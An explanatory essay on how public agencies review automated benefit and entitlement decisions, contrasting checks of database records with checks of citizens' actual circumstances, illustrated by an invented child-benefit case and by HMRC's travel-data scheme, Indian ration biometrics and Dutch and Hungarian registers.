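# Human review of automated administrative decisions: checking records or checking the citizen's circumstances

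## How an agency decides by computer and where people come in

Public agencies use computers to grant, refuse, suspend and reclaim benefits, student grants, tax refunds and other entitlements. They usually promise that a person will review the decision, either before it takes effect or when the citizen objects. The reviewer may confirm that the entries in the agency's databases support the decision, or may find out how the citizen actually lives.

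The invented case of Elin Marsh shows how the difference arises. She receives a monthly child benefit, which by law goes to parents living in the country. In July she flies abroad with her two children to see their grandmother, and three weeks later her brother brings them home by car and ferry. The border agency's passenger database now contains an outward flight but no return flight, while the benefit agency's database contains a home address and monthly payments. In September a program compares the two, finds a conflict, suspends the payment and prints a letter. In it, the agency tells Marsh that she appears to have left the country, that her benefit has stopped and that she may have to repay money received since July. She calls the number on the letter, but the call handler sees the same flight on a screen and cannot change anything. Marsh then complains in writing, and an official opens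 her file for the first time.

Parents have received such letters from HMRC, the British tax authority. It used travel data to open 23,794 enquiries into child benefit between August and October 2025, and by February 2026 it had handled over 22,500 calls from claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

### Decisions, registers and data matching

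An administrative decision determines what the law gives to or requires of a particular person or firm. In *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, a study of Danish agencies, Røhl (2022) calls it a direct exercise of public authority over individuals. Stopping Marsh's payment is an administrative decision, whereas raising child benefit for everybody is policy. It is also an automated decision, because a computer system produced all or most of its content, and it would still be one if an official signed the letter.

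Official definitions of automated decision-making vary in scope. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), for England and Wales, includes decisions that public bodies make using algorithms or artificial intelligence, with varying degrees of human input. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) includes the use of any digital technology that assists a decision. Both commissions are reviewing the subject because neither jurisdiction has a general law on it.

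Nobody has a full count of automated decisions. The most reliable figure Røhl could find comes from Sweden's national auditor, which reported that 13 agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated. In Britain, the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports 55 algorithmic tools on the charity's register as of 2025, though a single tool may decide many cases.

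These systems work on records, which are entries about a person in a database that an agency uses. A government register is an official database that an agency maintains for a class of people, things or events, such as residents, vehicles or deaths. An entry in a register can start or stop a payment without any further action by the person concerned. For example, the US Social Security Administration buys death records from the states so that it knows when to stop paying a pension, according to *Social Security Death Data* (2026) by GAO, the congressional auditor.

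Data matching compares records from two or more databases to find people whose entries conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) describes how this works in Do Not Pay, a US Treasury system that lets agencies search federal databases before they pay anyone. The agency sends a file of the people it is about to pay, and the system looks for each of them in databases such as death records, using an identifier like a name or Social Security number. An agency can send one large batch before a payment run or leave a file under continuous monitoring, which produces a match whenever someone's entry changes in either the agency's file or the federal database.

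The reliability of a match depends heavily on the identifier. A name alone gives a weak match, and the Treasury advises agencies using the online search to combine three identifiers. The Defense Department found that most of its matches were false, for example because a supplier's taxpayer number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number. In Marsh's case, the program found the right woman, and she did take that flight. The mistake was to infer from a missing return flight that she lived abroad.

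American law treats a computer match as a reason to look further. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Department of Justice text, as amended) bars an agency from stopping or cutting a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person its findings, and waited for the time to reply to run out. That time is 30 days if the programme has no period of its own. The Social Security Administration (1997) put the duties to verify and to give notice into its staff instructions. An agency's data board can waive verification if the information covers only the person's identity and the amount of benefit paid, and the board has high confidence in that information.

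Under these rules, Marsh would have received her letter before the money stopped. It is less clear how the agency would have verified the match. The statute refers to investigating and confirming specific information, such as whether a person had access to an asset, but the verification clause does not name the sources an agency must consult. A separate clause requires agencies to collect information directly from the person, as far as practicable, when that information may count against the person.

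In September 2025 the Treasury Secretary authorised four-year waivers for many uses of Do Not Pay. The waivers remove the need for the written agreements that agencies otherwise sign before matching data. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must still verify the data, notify the person and hear their response.

### Rules, scores and signatures

The program that stopped Marsh's benefit applied a fixed rule: if a parent flies out and no return flight appears within a set number of weeks, suspend payment. Some tax offices were using simple rule-based systems like this to calculate personal income tax as far back as the 1970s. They suit laws with an if/then structure but work poorly when an official must weigh several interests against each other.

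Automation can fail even when the rule is simple. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* describes a Danish tool for a welfare rule that depended on whether a claimant had worked 225 hours in the previous year. A software error cut people's benefits, and municipalities then had to check every case by hand, which took between 30 minutes and three hours per case.

Developers fit a predictive model to past cases, and the model then scores each new case by how closely it resembles those that turned out to be, for example, fraud or overpayment. The French welfare agency used a model that scored households for fraud risk and affected 13 million of them. Campaigners obtained its details in November 2023 after freedom of information requests. Their analysis showed that it treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as potential fraud risks. AlgorithmWatch reports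 that an automated suspension of benefits followed in many cases.

A reviewer can usually find the entry that triggered a rule-based result. In Marsh's case, it was one flight. A risk score, however, may draw on dozens of correct entries without establishing anything about what the household under review did.

Either kind of system can be fully or partially automated. In full automation, the result takes effect without an official. In partial automation, the system makes a recommendation, which an official accepts or rejects. The same software can be used both ways. Do Not Pay does not itself stop payments, and agencies normally decide what to do about a match, but the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employees' pensions, has payments stop automatically when a match is conclusive. Several US states have bought advisory tools. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a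 Newsweek article from late 2026, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia use artificial intelligence to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. Such a flag does not determine who handles it or what they do next.

### From meeting claimants to designing systems

Officials once learned about claimants by meeting them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky called public employees street-level bureaucrats if they deal directly with citizens and have real discretion over what those citizens get. He argued that their routines and shortcuts in effect become the policy. Chang and Brewer (2022) read him as tracing this discretion more to the dilemmas of the job than to the officials' own values.

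*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed the work of officials in two Dutch agencies. The first agency awarded student grants. Its officers knew many of their students, rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

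The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. To automate each step, it had to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the system produced the decision without them. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy.

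From about 1996 the typists began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system took income data from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities. The agency became a system-level bureaucracy, in which the people who design and connect the software have the central role.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer stopped the driver and chose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor and a judge might later weigh the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a central office sent out a fixed fine. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing, but the law no longer allowed this.

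In both agencies, discretion moved to the designers, who had to decide what a vague legal term would mean in code. They could get it wrong, and an administrative court rejected the student grant system's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis also see many benefits. With software deciding, no official looks out of the window to see who came by car, and research they cite found that decisions became legally sounder when an expert system supported them fully. The same research found most errors where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily, a form of automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency, in which an official presses a button, may be the worst of the three arrangements.

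Two Dutch cases from before 2002 cannot represent all of government. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, a description that clearly fits benefit agencies. They leave aside teaching, nursing and policing.

### Where a person can enter

Marsh met no official until she complained. A person can enter a case like hers at four points.

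The earliest point for human review is before the decision, when an official sees what the system proposes and can still stop it. The Dutch grant officer of the early 1980s reviewed cases at this point, as does whoever verifies a match under the US Privacy Act. An error that the official catches here does the claimant no harm. But agencies need staff to review every case, including the great majority in which nobody would have objected.

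After the decision, a person may look at the case because the citizen asks. This can be as slight as Marsh's telephone call. Bovens and Zouridis proposed a firmer arrangement, a charter in which the agency guarantees that a member of staff will assess a citizen's individual situation on request. How much such a request achieves depends on whether the person who answers it can change the decision. A complaint may also leave the decision unchanged, because the agency may treat it as a grievance about service and apologise only for the tone of the letter.

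Internal review is the formal version. Mullen (2021), in *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, defines it as a process in which an organisation reconsiders its own decision and the reviewer may replace it or require a new one. Supporters expect it to be quicker and cheaper than a tribunal and to show the agency its mistakes. Critics reply that it delays access to an independent body and wears claimants down with a second refusal. In Britain, Australia and Canada, claimants must generally go through internal review before they can appeal a social security decision. For most people it is also the final stage. The Law Commission observes that administrative review settles many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do.

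The last stage is an independent tribunal or court. On appeal, a tribunal can usually decide the case afresh on its merits. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the agency acted lawfully. Some people can seek only judicial review. Mullen cites an estimate that, after the British government restricted immigration appeals in 2014, about 12 per cent of 3.5 million yearly immigration decisions carried a right of appeal.

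Results can differ greatly between the last two stages. Mullen gives figures for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, from April 2013 to March 2019. The department made 3.3 million initial decisions and registered 750,000 requests for internal review. Its reviewers changed the award in 15 per cent of the reviews they completed. Tribunals overturned the department's decision in about 66 per cent of the cases they decided at a hearing. People who go on to a hearing probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so the gap does not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. These decisions also rested on assessments of disability and had little to do with data matching.

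The department argued that tribunals reached different results largely because they saw new evidence that its officials had not had. A parliamentary committee was unconvinced, and the department produced no statistics to support the claim. But if the department was right, its reviewers had been going over the same file used for the first decision.

Some review procedures confine the reviewer to the original evidence, while others allow new material. The citizen may do no more than ask for a review, or may also write to the reviewer or speak to them by telephone or in person. In the late 1960s, British officials carried out a fresh investigation if a claimant of Supplementary Benefit, a means-tested payment, pursued an appeal after an internal review had confirmed the decision. The investigator normally came from the regional office.

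The official who now has Marsh's file could check the passenger database again. It would still show her outward flight and no return flight, and the agency could truthfully tell her that a person had reviewed her case. The official could also ask the children's school whether they had been in class since September. Neither check is always better. If Marsh had really moved abroad, the flight record would be stronger evidence than her own account, and easier to obtain. So when an agency promises human review, it matters whether the reviewer looks at the system's calculation, the records, the claimant's circumstances, or the rule itself.

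## How a record can differ from a person's circumstances

The passenger database in Marsh's case was missing the journey home, though none of its entries were false. Records can also be wrong in other ways, some of them much harder to spot from an office.

### How entries go wrong

Some entries were correct when they were made but are now out of date. India supplies subsidised grain to households with a ration card, and each state keeps a database of the cards and the people listed on them. *Nationwide implementation of e-KYC procedure for beneficiaries towards ensuring 100% compliance* (2024), the Department of Food and Public Distribution's guidelines for the states, notes that most states still use databases they digitised long ago and that very few have tried to refresh the data. A card might therefore still list a son who moved away years ago.

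Other entries are missing because nobody made them. Hungarian health insurers reimburse patients for travel to treatment, but only if the healthcare provider enters the request in the computer system by the time of discharge. Csatlós (2025), in *Automation in Action*, examined case files at the Szeged court and found many patients who said the provider had failed to enter their request. The insurer's program found no request and refused them. An entry can also be incomplete. One Hungarian register gave the start date of a person's ban from public affairs, which takes away the right to vote, but no end date. The court assumed that the ban was still running.

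An entry can also belong to the wrong person. Two women called Bhuri Bai live about three kilometres apart in Rajasthan. According to Down To Earth's *Many go without ration, pension in villages*, a ration dealer mistakenly linked one woman's fingerprints to the other's identity number. Bhuri Bai Balai, who was due 5 kg of wheat a month, could then collect the 25 kg due to Bhuri Bai Daluram's family of five. When Bhuri Bai Daluram went to the counter, the machine showed that her family had already received its wheat. An official checking the same database would have seen a completed identity check and a completed sale.

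A booking records an intention to travel, but people miss flights or change their plans. Some of the British parents who lost child benefit had booked a trip but never left.

Even an accurate figure may measure something other than what the law requires. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, gives the example of income, which one organisation defines as monthly salary and another as salary plus any benefits and allowances. An Australian agency averaged people's annual income across fortnights, although the law required it to use what they earned in each one. In South Africa, a deposit that officials find in a bank account may be a loan from a relative rather than income. Hungarian statutes use similar terms for legally distinct kinds of residence, and Csatlós found that this caused trouble for citizens trying to register to vote.

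Finally, agencies copy each other's mistakes. Hungary's criminal records authority automatically sends data on voting bans to the office that runs the voter register. If the data are wrong, the electoral office repeats the error and has no power to correct it. A transfer can also fail for trivial reasons. *Challenges of Automated Decisions* (Csatlós, 2024) gives the example of a single extra space typed into a data field.

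### One address, many entitlements

Copying matters most when many agencies depend on one entry. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) studies this problem in the Dutch civil registry. Municipalities keep the registry, and other public bodies take people's addresses and other basic data from it instead of collecting their own, which engineers call master data management. Peeters and Widlak call its harmful side administrative exclusion through information architecture, meaning that people lose access to public services because of how agencies have connected their databases. Building on this work, Nouws and colleagues (2022) define a digital cage as a rigidity in algorithms and information architectures that leads automation to create its own reality.

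In the summary of a talk, NLUUG's *The Digital Cage*, Widlak gives the example of a model citizen called Esther, who loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her voting rights, because her work takes her abroad too often. The rules on parking and voting have different purposes, and a sensible official might want to know different things before applying each. But if both agencies take residence from the same address entry, one change to that entry ends both entitlements without either agency having to look at Esther's case.

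Moriau, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invisible to the state* that in Belgium, too, a home address gives people access to fundamental rights through the national register. People who drop out of the register take up fewer of their social rights.

Correcting one address is difficult because the agency that stops a payment usually does not maintain the entry it relied on, and the municipality that maintains the entry does not see the payment stop. Widlak argues that the government no longer knows who uses its data or what an error in a register causes, so it cannot see or fix the problems it creates. Bits of Freedom adds that agencies find it hard to explain decisions based on data they received from elsewhere, under standards that somebody else set. Esther would have to work out for herself that her parking permit, her vote and whatever else she had lost all depended on the same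 entry, and then find the office that could change it.

The central register is still a reasonable idea, because citizens give their details once and agencies stop holding conflicting versions of the same fact. When the municipality corrects an address, every agency can receive the correction. Under the older arrangement, Esther might have had to persuade each agency separately. A central register therefore probably reduces the number of small errors but makes each remaining one more damaging.

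### Refusals at the ration shop

Dealers at Indian ration shops must usually confirm a claimant's identity with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, even if they have known her for years. Aadhaar links each holder to stored fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The claimant puts a finger on a device, which compares the print with the one in the central database. If they do not match, she may go home without food.

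The fingerprint comparison tests whether a finger belongs to a particular ID number. It cannot establish whether a cardholder's household qualifies for grain under the National Food Security Act. A failed match is even weaker evidence, because age and manual work wear fingerprints away. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes a woman named Salvi who used to get around this with a one-time password that the dealer sent to her mobile phone. She lost that option in May, during a drive to make every cardholder complete e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), a biometric check of each person on the card. Her son, a day labourer with a household of five, has been supporting her.

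Officially, a failed match does not justify a refusal. Under the guidelines, dealers should ensure that no genuine beneficiary goes without grain because of a biometric failure, and repeated failures go to physical verification. If a person's Aadhaar details do not match the ration database, an official may reject the e-KYC only after field verification, and must record a reason. The guidelines also include a warning to officials that matching details do not guarantee that someone is a member of the family on the card.

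Local staff often lack the power to act on what they find. Down To Earth also reports the case of three women named Pani, whose pension records a local kiosk had mixed up. Pani Khema Ram's widow's pension of 1,150 rupees a month stopped in 2023, and when officials looked up her Aadhaar number they saw her neighbour's name and photograph. The block officer (a block is a division of a district) knew what had happened. He had seen about 280 such mismatches in one year, of which officials had corrected about 180. But corrections needed approval from the state capital, and in April 2024 the state stopped making them. All three women then had to close their accounts and start again, but the two who were still receiving money refused because they feared losing it. The officer wrote 15 or 16 letters asking for an easier solution.

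The ration dealer found a poor way around the Bhuri Bai error. He resumed giving Daluram's family its 25 kg and attached Balai's allocation to another household, which would not share its grain with her. Although he knew both women, he was not a good person to resolve the problem, because he had caused it and could move an entitlement from one family to another.

Dealers can also steal. Without a biometric check, a dealer can record a sale to somebody who never came and then sell the grain on the market. The best argument for requiring fingerprints is that they let the state check on the dealer as well as the customer.

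Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested the argument in the state of Jharkhand. The state government introduced compulsory fingerprint authentication in some areas before others, and a lottery determined which areas went first, so the economists could compare similar places with and without the requirement. The experiment covered about 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement alone did not reduce theft, but beneficiaries who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less.

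The government then used the devices' sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut the next delivery accordingly. This stage was a natural experiment because it was not randomly assigned. Corruption fell substantially, but a dealer who had already sold off his stock did not have the grain that the records implied, so the smaller deliveries left less for his customers. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

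The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors called Muralidharan and colleagues' summary of these results misleading, and argued that the short-lived stock adjustments hardly altered a diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors defended their interpretation. The randomised stage is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether to refuse food after a failed match, and it supports Drèze, because some people lost food and theft did not fall. The later stage suggests that transaction records can help to catch dishonest dealers, but a government could use them for that and still feed someone whose fingerprint fails. Muralidharan and colleagues also reviewed more than a decade of research on biometric authentication in Indian welfare, and the first of their five policy suggestions is to build in safeguards.

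The Indian government denies that e-KYC wrongly excludes people. It told Parliament that the process removes ineligible people and makes room for others in need. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports 24.9 million deleted cards since 2020 and points to e-KYC failures, technical glitches and outdated income norms. The total cannot settle the dispute, because it combines duplicate cards and ineligible households with any families that lost their food by mistake.

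Since July 2025, an amended order has also required states to temporarily disable any ration card that a household has not used for six months (SCC Online, 2025). The states then have three months to carry out field verification and e-KYC, according to the Rozana Spokesman. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that cardholders have three months to reactivate their cards through e-KYC. Six months without a recorded purchase may mean that a family has moved or no longer needs the grain, or that the machine kept rejecting somebody's fingerprint. In that last case, the family will have to use the same machine when it tries to reactivate the card.

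### When the record is better evidence

A person's own account can also be unreliable. People forget dates, fill in forms incorrectly and sometimes lie. In many of the Hungarian voter cases, the official register was right and the applicant had made the mistake, for example by giving a place of residence as a place of birth.

A claimant can also be sincere and well informed about her own life but wrong about her entitlement. In Hungary, the state stopped one parent's childcare payment because the disabled child had turned ten, the age at which the payment ended. The parent went to court, arguing that nothing in the family's situation had changed. The register already showed the child's date of birth, so a home visit would have added nothing. The authority's failing was that it did not give the reason until it had to defend itself in court.

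Some facts are visible only in databases. In a letter of August 2023, the Indian food department counted 228,027 remaining duplicates among Jharkhand's ration entries, all but 790 of them involving another state. A dealer could not have discovered these by looking at the person in front of him. However, the department treats two entries with the same Aadhaar number as only a suspected duplicate, because a clerk may have attached the number to the wrong person. States have 90 days to verify such a case in the field, and the beneficiary then has 180 days to choose one card or correct the data.

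Registers also help an agency treat like cases alike. A Dutch grant officer once gave a girl less because she could sew, and a date of birth leaves no room for that sort of judgement. Csatlós lists uniform practice, fewer human errors, speed and low cost among the advantages of automation. Using a register can also spare people intrusive questions, though Bits of Freedom sees a danger in this. When officials had to visit or phone to find out about somebody, the person knew about the inquiry. Now officials can draw conclusions from existing data, and the person may learn of it only when the consequences arrive.

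For some entitlements, the register entry is itself the legal condition. Hungarian law allows an authority to decide without a human if it already has the data or can easily get them, nobody opposes the application, and the law leaves no discretion. The program looks for a data match and issues the decision if it finds one or refuses if it does not. In 2023 about 85 per cent of Hungary's automated decisions worked like this, mostly when people asked for certificates based on state registers. If a certificate only has to state what a register contains, an official has nothing to investigate outside the register.

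Voting is a harder example. Only people on Hungary's electoral roll may vote, so an official who finds no entry for someone is right that she cannot vote. But the roll draws on other registers, including those for addresses and criminal records, which are supposed to match people's actual circumstances. A spelling mistake in another database may keep someone off the roll. The official would then be right that she currently cannot vote, but would not know whether she should be on the roll.

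### How far an entry binds an official

Hungarian courts presume that the data in the electoral register are accurate, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. This is difficult for people who do not know which entry caused the refusal, or even that they have to prove anything. In the travel claims, patients succeeded when they had a document proving that they had asked for reimbursement or that the data were wrong. The refusal stood when they had no such proof. In at least one successful case, the authority changed its decision without a trial.

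Dutch tax law goes further. A post by Leiden Security and Global Affairs quotes research from 2018 which found that the law makes key registry data decisive and is therefore based on "a fictional state of the facts". This provides certainty, since a tax office could hardly recheck where everyone lives each time it sends out a bill. In 2011, however, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy warned that the government was ignoring margins of error and shifting data problems onto citizens. The council wanted officials to start by assuming that information was probably inaccurate or out of date.

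An official may therefore have good reason to doubt an entry and still lack the authority to change it. The Dutch statute on the population register requires agencies to use the register's authenticated entries, but also to notify the municipality when they reasonably doubt one. An agency that has done so no longer has to rely on the entry. India's guidelines give more of the work to the official who finds the mismatch. That official must arrange field verification, tell the beneficiary about any discrepancy, allow time to supply documents, and let the person restart e-KYC after a rejection.

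Hungary's general code on administrative procedure lets someone who has received an automated decision ask the authority to repeat the procedure with a human official. None of the automated decisions that Csatlós examined mentioned this right, and in practice the switch to a full procedure does not happen.

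## What a reviewer can check: the calculation, the record, the circumstances and the rule

A citizen who asks for a human official cannot tell from the word "review" what the official will check. The official might check the calculation, the record, the citizen's circumstances or the rule, and an agency can truthfully call any of these human review.

In a calculation check, the official determines whether the system applied its rule correctly to the records it had. In a record check, the official consults the same or other databases to see whether the records support the decision. In a circumstances check, the official seeks evidence of the citizen's situation from outside the databases, usually from the citizen. In a rule check, the official considers whether applying the rule gives a lawful and proportionate result in the citizen's case.

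Elin Marsh's suspension would pass a calculation check and a record check but fail a circumstances check and a rule check. If the program suspends payment when eight weeks pass after an outward flight without a return flight, the calculation is right, because Marsh flew on 5 July and the program ran on 10 September, more than nine weeks later. The official then searches the passenger database again and finds the same outward flight. Payroll records might have cleared her, but she is self-employed, so no employer reports her wages. The address register still lists her house, but it would also do so if she had moved abroad without telling anyone, so nothing in the records contradicts the program.

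The official now rings the children's school and learns that both children have been in class since term began. Marsh sends a copy of the ferry booking. She lives in the country, so the decision fails a circumstances check. It also fails a rule check. Three weeks at a grandmother's house do not change where a family lives, so when the agency applies the program's rule to Marsh, it stops money that she is entitled to by law.

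A decision can fail a rule check even when the agency has all its facts right. British child benefit law makes an exception for crown servants, who work for the government abroad. If Marsh had such a job, the flight record would be accurate and a telephone call would confirm that she lived overseas, yet she would keep the benefit. The Australian agency that averaged annual income across fortnights could have had every annual figure right and still applied an unlawful rule.

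Whether an official is checking records or circumstances does not depend on the official's skill. An expert who spends an hour comparing five databases is checking records, and a clerk who asks a mother where she lives is checking circumstances, though perhaps poorly. A request for Marsh's bank statements is harder to classify because a bank's computer produced them. It counts as a circumstances check because it gives the agency evidence that its own databases do not hold and gives her a chance to explain an odd entry.

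HMRC's use of travel data is a good test of these distinctions because HMRC moved, dropped and restored several checks within about eighteen months.

### What the travel data recorded and missed

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week. The claimant must normally be present and ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, but HMRC relies on parents to tell it when they leave. It may receive a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC originally estimated its losses from families who had left at £10 million to £30 million a year, out of total child benefit fraud and error estimated at £270 million for 2024–25.

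In 2021 HMRC began talking to the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using international travel data to find these families. The data came mainly from the passenger details that carriers must send before a journey, so they included people who never boarded. In *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, The Detail, a news site that investigated the scheme with the Guardian, mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

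The Home Office could not correct for this with border records. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the data on people arriving were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. HMRC also limited the scheme to flights at first, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, as Marsh's children did in the invented case, could still appear to be abroad. Families in Northern Ireland often came home through Ireland, across the land border, where no carrier sends passenger details.

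HMRC knew about many of these gaps. The Home Office had advised it that travel data could not settle residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told MPs much the same in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The scheme's success therefore depended on what officials did after a match.

### Payroll checks in the pilot

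The data-sharing law required the departments to begin with a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who had apparently been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. This threshold left a margin, because an absence of more than eight weeks normally ends entitlement, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

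HMRC staff first used record checks to remove 79 cases, including those of claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit or were crown servants abroad. Removing the crown servants also served as a rule check, because HMRC recognised that living abroad did not disqualify them.

Experienced compliance officers then searched Pay As You Earn, the system through which British employers report wages and deduct tax, for claimants who had continued to work in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This required some judgement because people living abroad can also appear in the system. A retired person in Spain may receive a company pension, an international employer may have posted someone overseas, and a company director can draw a salary without living in the UK. The officers also had to interpret gaps in pay. They removed 527 cases, or 12 per cent of the original matches.

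This was also a record check, though a skilled one. Nobody contacted the family, and the officers could clear only people who had an employer, which excluded parents who were self-employed or out of work. Its great advantage was that the families it cleared kept their money and never had to prove anything.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 cases, suspended the payments at once and asked the claimants for evidence that they lived in the UK. It also invited them to telephone interviews, an early form of circumstances check, but few attended and HMRC dropped the interviews during the pilot. It found 61 per cent of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries, and took the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But it had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families, 39 per cent of those under enquiry.

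The pilot's results looked even better before claimants challenged them. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that the pilot removed 2,600 people from the benefit. The National Audit Office later counted 2,245, about 14 per cent fewer. This is consistent with a report in The Detail that HMRC or a tribunal reversed around 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal.

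### How a staffing shortage moved the check

For the full scheme, HMRC had planned to use staff who had investigated tax credits, an older benefit that was closing. Those staff were not free in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them to carry out before an enquiry. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials moved the check to the end of the process.

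John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, later told the Treasury Committee that the change was meant to streamline the process. Officials would consider payroll evidence together with the claimant's answers when making the final decision. The process still included the same record check, but because HMRC suspended payment at the start of an enquiry, a check at the end could only give a family back money it had already gone without.

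HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to make such decisions at a working level. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and no committee had the job of approving its move from pilot to normal operation. HMRC's internal auditors concluded in December 2025 that staff had made key decisions at too low a level, without enough challenge or any formal risk assessment. HMRC's customer service specialists did not help design the letters.

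Outside oversight did not make up for this. A cross-government board had monitored the pilot and recommended a wider rollout, but its remit was data sharing. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter and did not tell the board about the planned changes before final approval in July 2025. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about such major changes.

The period in which the Home Office searched for absences also changed, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to the previous five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched looked about the same as before. The data-sharing agreement allowed the longer period, but searching five years brought in parents whose children were born after the supposed absence. A calculation check comparing the dates in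 a sample of matches with the period HMRC meant to use would probably have exposed the mistake before any letters went out.

HMRC had considered eligible claimants in advance, but only briefly. Its equality assessment predicted that the scheme would affect less than 1 per cent of recipients and give the eligible ones a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC was right about the share affected, since 23,794 families are about 0.3 per cent of recipients, but badly wrong about the burden.

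### Suspension first, questions afterwards

From August 2025 HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, as it had in the pilot, but it no longer checked payroll records first. Staff had removed about 5 per cent of the matches for other reasons, such as a claimant's death, but for most families HMRC acted on the travel match before seeking other evidence of where they lived.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end entitlement, because a member of staff took each step and followed guidance. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a letter in which Marks made the narrower statement that HMRC took no automated decisions to end entitlement. Both statements may accurately describe who operated the system. But when payments were suspended, the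 official had little information beyond the match, so most of the content of the decision came from the computer.

The letter that followed began a circumstances check. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. These could show where a family lived, and a school letter is strong evidence about a child. Gathering them all within a month was hard.

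Claimants whose flight had gone to a country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. Some people who move to Europe keep their right to child benefit under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and HMRC lengthened the form because it had learned in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. In effect, the long form combined a circumstances check with the facts needed for a rule check. But HMRC did not test it first, and sent it to every traveller to the area, whatever their nationality or immigration status. HMRC could not say how many people received the long form, though it believes they were the majority.

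A parent who had returned from two weeks in France might therefore have to answer dozens of questions relevant only to people who had emigrated. Some claimants told journalists that the demands were intrusive and distressing, especially after a sudden loss of income.

If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit. Silence is some evidence that a family has left, since people who live abroad may never see a letter sent to their old British address. It is weaker evidence than a reply, because people also miss letters or give up on a 73-question form. At the hearing in January 2026, Marks said that HMRC had 5,600 open enquiries in which the customer had not responded to calls or letters and "is deemed to have left the country". In HMRC's later figures, the number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Much of that rise probably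 came from closing the cases of people who had not answered, so HMRC had tried to check their circumstances but had learned nothing about them.

### Payroll records again, and the telephone

Calls rose sharply in October and MPs began to complain. Around the middle of the month, HMRC saw that something was wrong. By the end of October it had stopped opening new cases and restored a simplified payroll check for families already under enquiry. As a result, it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November.

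HMRC trained its new staff to do the simplified check. The staff shortage had seemed to rule out a payroll check in May, but a rougher version was possible once HMRC was willing to design one. If HMRC had run it before suspending anyone's payments, several thousand families would have kept theirs throughout.

HMRC also gave claimants four more weeks to respond and set up a dedicated telephone team. A claimant could now confirm eligibility by phone without sending documents. This was a circumstances check, because the official asked the claimant about the family's situation, but the claimant's word might be the only evidence. Marks called it "a very high-trust model" and said HMRC had reinstated claims after a phone call or any other contact it could get.

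By mid-November, HMRC had completed 76 per cent of its enquiries into families it eventually confirmed as eligible, and by the end of December it had completed 93 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent were roughly 1,000 families. HMRC could not calculate how long reinstatement took on average. It backdated the payments and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

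### How many eligible families lost payments

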